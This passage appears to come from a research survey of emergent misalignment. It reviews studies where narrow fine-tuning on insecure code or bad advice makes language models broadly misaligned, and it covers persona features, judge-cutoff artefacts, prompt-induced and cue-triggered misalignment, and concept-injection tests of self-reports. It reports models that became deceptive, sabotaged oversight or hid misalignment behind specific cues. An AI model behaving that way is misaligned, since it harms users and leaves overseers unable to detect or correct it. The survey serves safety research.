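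Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on nearly the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the broad effect as absent in both cases, while Nadaf writes more cautiously that the educational framing largely removed it. Since the insecure code was almost identical with and without that framing, the purpose implied by the request must also matter.

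Betley's team measured misalignment by having GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 on coherence. They found that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight after seeing results, for "showcasing interesting behavior". The 6% is therefore the fairer figure, though neither is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

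### Why it is called emergent

Fine-tuning does not make a model larger, so the scale-based definition doesn't apply directly. The misalignment is emergent in roughly the first of the senses that Rogers and Luccioni listed, because nothing in the training examples praises dictators. The word "emergent" also expresses surprise, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to that in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that one can predict which questions will bring out misalignment from how far the questions are from the training data, and they prefer to call the effect ordinary generalisation.

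Model size still affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three more showed the effect with one seed. Nadaf's own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter model reversed Betley's contrast. Insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational version produced 4.5–8.0%.

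Small models can also become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. Part of this increase may be narrow learning, since their test also includes questions about harm and safety, but other researchers have found strong effects in small models too. The apparent size threshold therefore applies to insecure code, or to particular ways of training on it, rather than to emergent misalignment in general.

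### A turn in the path of a small adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment during training when a model becomes misaligned. They reduced the fine-tuning to a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. With $r = 1$, the matrix $B$ is one column, so the adapter can only add multiples of one direction to the activations, and researchers can follow that direction through training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Turner's models with as few as 14 billion parameters could reach 40% misalignment while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

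Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain the measure. If $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at training step $t$, one compares where it was five steps earlier with where it is five steps later:

$$s_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions, so $s_t = -1$. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Turner and colleagues found a sudden turn of this kind and a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

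If the turn reliably accompanied the change in behaviour, developers could watch for it during training without asking the model anything. But fine-tuning changes many things about a model at once, so the turn might mark some other change.

### How much of the change is misalignment

Arnold and Lörch (2025) tried to separate these changes. They borrowed the term "order parameter" from physics, where it means a quantity that tracks which phase a material is in. Their order parameters are traits one can name in plain language, and each measures how much of the total change in a model's output the trait accounts for. One way to write such a share is

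$$\text{share} = \frac{D(\text{trait before},\ \text{trait after})}{D(\text{text before},\ \text{text after})}$$

where $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. Sorting answers by a trait throws information away, so for the usual choices of $D$ the share cannot exceed 1. Suppose fine-tuning made every answer recognisably different and raised the proportion of harmful answers from 0% to 20%. With a common distance called total variation, the whole change would be 1 and the change in harmfulness 0.2, so harmfulness would account for 20%.

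According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the shift in behaviour. Alignment also declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Even a small share can be harmful, because a few dangerous answers can matter more than many changes of tone. But the small share is a problem for internal signatures, because any measure of the total movement of the weights will mostly track changes other than alignment. The turn Turner describes could mark the point where the model picked up a new style.

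### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for internal features tied specifically to misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Researchers can often guess what a direction represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The researchers compared each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and used activation steering to add each one to the original GPT-4o. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.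 Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies one of the many kinds of character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Amplifying a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to make the fine-tuning data more probable, but that character has other bad habits as well. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that Wang's team had rewarded for wrong answers.

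The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had picked the feature from a very large dictionary for its connection with misalignment in some of the same models. The steering results are stronger evidence, but they show only that the feature can produce the behaviour, not that fine-tuning produced it through that feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds some independent support. In every model it covers, fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Most of the features that changed a lot had no obvious link to alignment, which is consistent with Arnold and Lörch's 3%.

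Nadaf tested whether the persona is necessary. He took a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its capacity to portray any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, either because the trained model had other routes to the same behaviour or because the later intervention was weaker. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes a softer method that penalises changes in misalignment features during fine-tuning. Nadaf notes that misalignment returned when that training continued for a second pass through the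 data.

A single internal direction may also not represent misalignment in every fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues first rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content. Training on the code versions caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment than training on the advice versions. They then extracted a direction from each of several misaligned models and compared the directions. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. In another model, the directions from the advice and code versions of the same medical content had a similarity of only 0.46. A signature that works for models trained on bad advice may therefore fail for models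 trained on code.

### Signals at low doses of bad data

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

This is a promising warning sign for a developer checking a model before release, but the gap between 5% and 25% does not establish that the model changed internally before its behaviour changed. The feature's activity is an average, which can rise a little, whereas the misalignment score counts only answers that a strict grader places beyond a cutoff. The score could therefore have stayed at zero even if the answers had become slightly worse at 5%. A measure that also captured small changes in behaviour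 might have changed at the same dose as the feature.

The team also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat.

### Repeated cycles of good and bad advice

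In July 2026, Rao and colleagues challenged both the behavioural evidence and Turner's signature. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three stages, on either risky, safe and risky answers or safe, risky and safe answers, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 in separate runs. At regular intervals, the model answered Betley's eight questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

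Rao and colleagues found that training a model on risky advice made it misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples were then enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed. However, the safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers had made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, they could misalign the realigned model again.

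Misalignment still fell soon after the switch to safe answers of matched length, but the model's resistance to a second round of bad advice disappeared. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which states that the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared. It is unclear why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so the safe phase may simply have trained the model harder than the risky phases did.

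Rao's team also computed the turning measure. It spiked around step 200 in the first risky phase, but they saw no matching change in the misalignment rate. The spike did not recur when they misaligned the model again. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse, and the swings grew over successive phases. If this holds up, a turn in the adapter's path is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

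Nadaf's paper replies directly that the length difference was in safe answers that Rao's team had created, not in the datasets behind the original findings, and that losing an apparent immunity makes misalignment look more persistent, not less. It also criticises the turning results for having no repeated seeds, no significance test and no estimate of what chance would produce. Rao and colleagues also appear to have compared turns computed for the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a graph labelled as showing the rank-32 adapter. If the label is correct, the lack of correlation is weak evidence.

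The behavioural results are also limited because they come mainly from one model and one dataset, and 400 answers to eight questions are much weaker evidence than answers to 400 questions. In Nadaf's fine-tunes on code, three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer, and the same question produced the most in every model. Other studies also support quick realignment. Wang and colleagues realigned a GPT-4o model with 35 steps of training on secure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low misalignment after most combinations of bad and then good training in three models, including the one Rao's team used. These experiments did not test whether realignment lasts.

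Rao and colleagues say they reproduced emergent misalignment and do not deny that it exists. Their best-supported point is that controls matter, because a difference in answer length was enough to reverse a conclusion about whether realignment lasts. Li's experiments with format support the same point. Researchers who compare good and bad training data therefore need to match the two sets in every other respect.

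### How a judge's cutoff can create a jump

Rao and colleagues also raise the objection that Schaeffer's team made about benchmark scores, that a coarse measure can turn steady change into a jump. With a model judge, the cause is the cutoff at 30. Suppose that the alignment scores at each checkpoint form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that the average falls steadily during fine-tuning:

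| Average alignment score | Answers that count as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

Each row is 10 points below the last, but the misalignment rate barely moves at first and then shoots up.

Real judges can make this worse by giving mostly round scores. Nadaf examined 2,100 scores that his judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave to a misaligned model. Every score was a multiple of five, and more than four-fifths were 20 or 30. Of those two scores, only 20 counts as misaligned. If a judge gave only those two scores and the share of 20s rose from 10% to 60%, the misalignment rate would rise by 50 percentage points, but the average score would fall by just 5 points, from 29 to 24.

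The coherence cutoff can make a model appear to recover from misalignment when it hasn't. When Nadaf added his persona directions to an unmodified model, misalignment rose to 45.4% as the intervention got stronger. At the next strength it dropped to 5.4%, because only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, although 87% of those were misaligned.

These problems do not make the misalignment itself an artefact. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cutoff anywhere between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the pattern of differences before and after fine-tuning. Judges also agree with people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between their judge's scores and human scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that agreement also depends on whether researchers require a score below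 30 from at least one of two judges or from both. A comparison between a fine-tuned model and its control is therefore much safer than a claim about the exact step at which misalignment began.

Averages avoid the cutoff on single answers, but they still show some suddenness. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the average gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code control stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. They conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned, and that stopping early usually prevents it. Their date for the onset still depends on a threshold, because they looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference, and a larger test might have detected a difference sooner. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however,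 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned.

Nadaf used a measure with no judge at all, the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to prepared misaligned and aligned answers:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_\theta(a_i^{\text{mis}} \mid q_i) - \log p_\theta(a_i^{\text{al}} \mid q_i)\Big]$$

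Here $q_i$ is a question and $a_i^{\text{mis}}$ and $a_i^{\text{al}}$ are the two answers. During training on insecure code, this margin rose by 37.4 in the first 20 steps and by only 39.5 in total after 375 steps, which suggests that the change came very early. But training on the same code with an educational framing raised the margin by 35.0, so most of the increase did not depend on bad intent. A smooth measure can move well before the change that researchers want to date, just as the Brier scores improved before models could answer any questions.

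## Misalignment from training compared with misalignment from prompts

A prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. In 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples of bad behaviour in the context can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, without any change to its weights. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's team explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. Because the answers can look like those of a fine-tuned model, researchers have compared which questions elicit harmful answers in each case and what happens inside the network.

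### Harmful examples in the context

Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful text in a prompt is enough to cause misalignment or whether it matters how the text is presented. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers to questions about finance or extreme sports, either as answers an assistant had given or as documents to consult. Gemini then answered 64 test questions, many of them on other subjects. Averaged over ten different sets of answers, misalignment was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports, when the answers were presented as an assistant's rather than as documents. With the documents, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned.

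Every set produced a gap, ranging from 11 to 44 points. On the 35 test questions that did not concern money, danger or health, misalignment was still about 30% with the examples and about 1% with the documents.

The question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label presented the pairs as bad examples. On the same 35 questions, harmful documents plus an instruction to continue their pattern produced 54% misaligned answers in both subjects, while harmless documents with that instruction produced none. So in Gemini, the effect needs both harmful content and a reason to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict this. The original examples worked without that instruction, probably because a series of assistant answers with a space for the next one already implies that the model should continue the pattern.

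This prompt effect depends heavily on the model's weights. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap than Gemini, at 10.9 points on finance, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. The source of the harmful answers also mattered for Grok, which gave misaligned answers 35% of the time after finance replies presented as its own, but less than 2% of the time after output from a software tool. Gemini, when told to continue the pattern, did so whichever source the answers appeared to come from.

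Human checks make it unlikely that the model judge created the gap. People rated 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and their ratings agreed closely. They rated 31.3% of the answers given after finance examples as misaligned, compared with 27.5% for the judge. In a further check of 80 answers, a human rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more.

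A system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence cut misalignment from 40–56% to zero, with 105 answers in each condition. A developer can therefore undo this kind of misalignment without changing the weights, at least for the simple attacks tested.

The number of examples may also affect misalignment differently in prompts than in training. The finance gap in Gemini was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. In most of the fine-tuning runs by Zhang and colleagues, misalignment kept rising as the model fitted its narrow data better. But the number of examples in a prompt is not the same measure as how closely a model fits its data, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

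### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues looked for a difference in which questions get harmful answers. If fine-tuning teaches a model to behave badly on one kind of input, the harm should be worst on questions that resemble the training data. A model that has taken on an evil character should be harmful whether or not the question resembles that data.

To measure resemblance, they ran the original model on the training prompts before any fine-tuning and averaged its activations in one layer. Call this average $\mu$. For a test question with activation $a$, the distance is

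$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot \mu}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

The distance between a question and the training data is 0 if their vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the groups' distances and their average harmfulness. A correlation of −1 means that average harmfulness falls from each group to the next one farther from the training data.

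On 822 real user questions that a model could answer harmfully, the correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it averaged −0.07, so the questions near the training data were not simply more dangerous to begin with. Averaging within groups removes a lot of noise, so the correlation for single questions must be weaker. The researchers reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

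In separate supporting work, Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on each test question to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. These predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions.

Li's team then compared three ways of making a model misaligned: fine-tuning it on insecure code, giving it a system prompt that tells it to be evil, and putting eight harmful question-and-answer examples in its context. They used 2,000 unfiltered user questions for this comparison because they had selected the earlier 822 questions with the help of an evil system prompt.

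| Correlation of harmfulness with distance | Fine-tuned | Evil system prompt | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Fine-tuning gave a clearly negative correlation in all four models, while the results for prompts varied widely. The evil prompt's average of −0.08 is misleading, partly because a strong negative correlation in Olmo and a strong positive one in Gemma cancel out. In Olmo, the evil prompt gave the same pattern as fine-tuning, so someone who measured −0.65 in an Olmo model of unknown history could not tell which had caused it.

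The comparison is also flawed because Li and colleagues seem to have measured distance from the insecure code in all three columns, although the prompted models never saw that code. The eight examples in their context were general questions. If a prompted model generalised from those examples just as a fine-tuned model does from its data, it would be most harmful on questions like them, which may be far from code. The +0.43 could therefore come from the same kind of generalisation applied to different examples. A fairer test would measure distance from the examples each model learned from, or put the insecure code itself in the context.

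The results are good evidence that the content of training data affects where harm appears, and that fine-tuning on code is not equivalent to giving the model an evil prompt. They are much weaker evidence that learning from context generalises differently from training.

### Whether distance can serve as a signature

A developer who has the training data and the original model could use distance from the training data as one piece of evidence. If harmfulness fell steeply with that distance in the fine-tuned model but not in the original model under the same prompt, training would be the more likely cause of the misalignment. An outside evaluator usually has neither the data nor the original model, so cannot make this comparison.

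The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, it changed sign for Gemma fine-tuned on insecure code. Gemma's activations at that layer nearly all pointed the same way and differed mainly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, though not for insecure code, the correlation is also harder to interpret because questions near the training data tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully.

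Distance also did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions and scored the answers of fine-tuned models. Harmfulness varied between versions of the same question by an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, but the correlation between harmfulness and distance was at most 0.12 in absolute value. Even meaningless changes to a prompt can therefore strongly affect a fine-tuned model's misalignment.

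They had more success when they fitted a direction $v$ to predict harmfulness from the original model's activations and used $(a - \mu)^{\top} v$ as the score. This score correlated with harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.75 for the random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting $v$ requires harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model, so the method cannot give a warning before training.

Distance helps explain why rewriting advice as code weakened emergent misalignment, since advice data are closer to ordinary user questions than code is. Distance may also explain why subtracting the insecure-code direction in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Subtracting the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.3%.

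Models can become misaligned even when their training data contain no bad behaviour, which also fits Li's account. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was inappropriate. Misaligned answers on gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. It is not obvious why training on such data would lead a model to adopt an evil character.

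### Evidence for shared causes

Other researchers think that training and prompts work through the same internal mechanisms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

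Suppose that the Assistant is malicious with a probability of 1%, that a malicious programmer would slip insecure code into an answer half the time, and that a competent one would do so 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to about 34%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would provide it and the probability would stay at 1%. This explains why presenting the code as teaching material makes such a difference. (The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation.)

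A prompt can supply the same kind of evidence, so on this account training and prompts should overlap as causes of misalignment. Marks and colleagues say that in many cases, fine-tuning and in-context learning change a model's character through the same representations of traits. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

Some of the best support comes from activation directions that researchers derived from prompts and then found to be involved in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers obtained such vectors by comparing activations under evil and kind system prompts, and found that narrow fine-tuning broadly shifted models' personas.

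Nadaf's persona directions also came from prompts. The model processed the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Only the description differed, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Removing these directions during training prevented misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it. This is the strongest evidence here for a shared cause, because interventions, and not just resemblance, link the effect of a prompt to the effect of training.

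The directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random directions. Three separately fine-tuned models also moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. However, all three had trained on bad advice, for which Li and colleagues also found agreement. Nadaf's one model had already been instruction-tuned, so the results do not show that the directions formed in pretraining.

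*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned fine-tune. This suggests that different training sets produce misalignment through a common route, but the comparison included only fine-tuned models, so it provides no evidence about prompts.

### Imitating a prompt by steering

If prompts and training share a route, it should be possible to reproduce the effect of a prompt by changing activations directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They generated an answer with a prompt that called for a trait such as sycophancy, then ran the same answer through the model with and without that prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary activation steering adds the same amount everywhere,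 so they trained a function $\lambda$ to set the strength at each token:

$$A_i' = A_i + \alpha\,\lambda(A_i)\,z$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $z$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Varying the strength across tokens outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. One direction, applied unevenly, can therefore reproduce much of a prompt's effect for some traits, though Heyman and Vandeputte found that this does not work for every instruction. The experiment does not show whether fine-tuning also acts so unevenly. If it does not, the pattern across tokens might help distinguish the effects of fine-tuning from those of prompting.

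Misaligned traits seem especially easy to produce with steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared ordinary steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4 for misaligned traits such as deception. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A plausible reason is that a tendency to deceive is already available as a direction inside the model, while imitating someone like Marie Curie requires facts that a single direction can't supply. But steering also reduced average coherence across all behaviours from about 88 to 49, so similar trait scores don't mean the answers were similar.

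A direction in a model's activations can also reproduce the effect of training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, by Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), reports that a model became broadly misaligned when steered with activation differences from a narrowly fine-tuned version of it.

There is at least one difference between steering and training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to others. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a single line:

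$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The $p$'s are the rates of the behaviour in the two subjects. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope $\beta$ for unsafe answers than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects, so unsafe behaviour spread less for the same amount of learning.

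Steering didn't reproduce this pattern in the one model they tested. Its effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall with depth. So two interventions can produce the same bad advice but differ in how the behaviour spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues' line would also be a useful test for prompts. If models misaligned by a prompt fell on a different line from fine-tuned ones, the relation between subjects could be a signature that can be measured without access to activations.

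### Damage to the model's characters

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets, and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can show very different mixes of these behaviours. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model with the same overall rate may also misbehave in different ways.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest one such difference. They propose that harmful fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards a darker character and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

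They had four models play 100 characters and answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times for each item. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating by character $p$ on item $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. The two measures are

$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\big[\operatorname*{sd}_{p}(\mu_{pq})\big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname*{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

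Susceptibility ($S$) is high when the characters differ a lot from one another. Robustness ($R$) is high when each character gives the same answer every time.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its ratings, up from 19%. A control trained on secure code did so for 48%. On average across the four models, insecure code raised $S$ by 70% and lowered $R$ by 75%. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain these changes, since none of the models had a detectable drop on MMLU, and GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly on a simple task that required the same kind of reply.

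When the original models were prompted to play toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness, so they did not resemble any of the toxic characters tested. They might resemble a character that was not tested, but indiscriminately high ratings look more like damage to the model than a coherent villainous character.

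The evidence for collapse is weaker where the benign controls changed too. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered $R$ by 60%, so most of the loss of consistency occurs with any fine-tuning. In Qwen3, it also cut the coherence of ordinary answers from 99 to 46 on a 100-point scale. Three other harmful datasets raised $S$ by only 4–16% in two Qwen models, and several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error.

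Costa and Vicente also found that Qwen3's activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The effect was clearest in the last layers, but each condition had only one training run. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the two measures, reports that $R$ differs greatly between model families. A low $R$ is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score before fine-tuning.

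### Misalignment that needs both training and a prompt

Sometimes it takes both training and a prompt to produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answers in a coding format, the figure rose to 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt.

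The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were safe. A message about being bored on a fishing trip led to misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, and one about being bored on a road trip never did. Li's account would predict this, because mentioning fish makes a question more like the harmful part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas" that appear only in certain contexts. The two accounts are compatible if training strengthens a persona the model already has, and strengthens it more in some contexts than in others.

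Misalignment that appears mainly when prompts resemble the training data can make a failed fix look successful. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misalignment nearly disappeared on the standard questions, but it was about ten times as high with the coding prompt, though still only 0.4%. The educational version of the insecure code had seemed almost harmless in earlier work. GPT-4.1 trained on it showed near-zero misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% when the questions had an educational framing like the one in training. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o.

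A similar problem affects inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model is less likely to generalise it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with and without such a prompt. The model trained without the prompt gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question had the same unusual formatting as the training data. Most of the models trained with the prompt almost never did so unless the prompt was present again, in which case they did so nearly every time. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the size of the risk is hard to predict.

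These cases show that a removal test can mistake a joint effect of training and prompt for a prompt effect. Deleting the coding instruction from the GPT-4o model's prompt removes nearly all the misalignment, but the original model stays aligned with the same instruction. The misalignment comes from the training and the instruction together, so it can't be divided into a percentage due to each. The test also depends on finding the right cue. A developer can look for likely cues in the training data, but an outside tester who doesn't know that the data contained poisonous fish recipes has little reason to ask about fishing.

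## Self-reports tested by changing activations

A tester who can't see a model's training data will find it hard to use the model's account of its internal state as evidence. Pretraining text is full of people and fictional machines describing their inner lives, so a model can write a convincing account that doesn't depend on its actual state. The question also often supplies the answer. For example, asking a model whether it fears shutdown mentions both the fear and the shutdown. Even a true answer may prove little, since a model that calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training.

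To test whether a model's self-report reflects its internal state, researchers need to change that state without changing the text. If the report then changes to match, the text cannot be the cause. Rewording the question doesn't allow this test, because a new prompt changes both the internal state and the expected answer. Since the researchers know what they changed, they can also check whether the report is correct.

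### Concept injection

Concept injection is activation steering used for this purpose. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried it on nine Claude models at Anthropic. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations in one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

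$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

As with Nadaf's persona directions, the difference represents what distinguishes the prompts, in this case bread. During the test, $h'$ replaces the activation $h$ in the same layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The test prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind on some trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the reply. Control trials use the same text with no injection.

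Another Claude model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected concept and name the right one. The claim had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

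Most injections failed. Weak ones usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the reply or turned it into gibberish. In one case, after an injection of "oceans", the model denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

### The four criteria

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that fails |
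|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the report without going through the model's own output | A model reads its last three sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
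| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own before reporting it | A model writes "I am thinking about" and an injection pushes out the word "love" |

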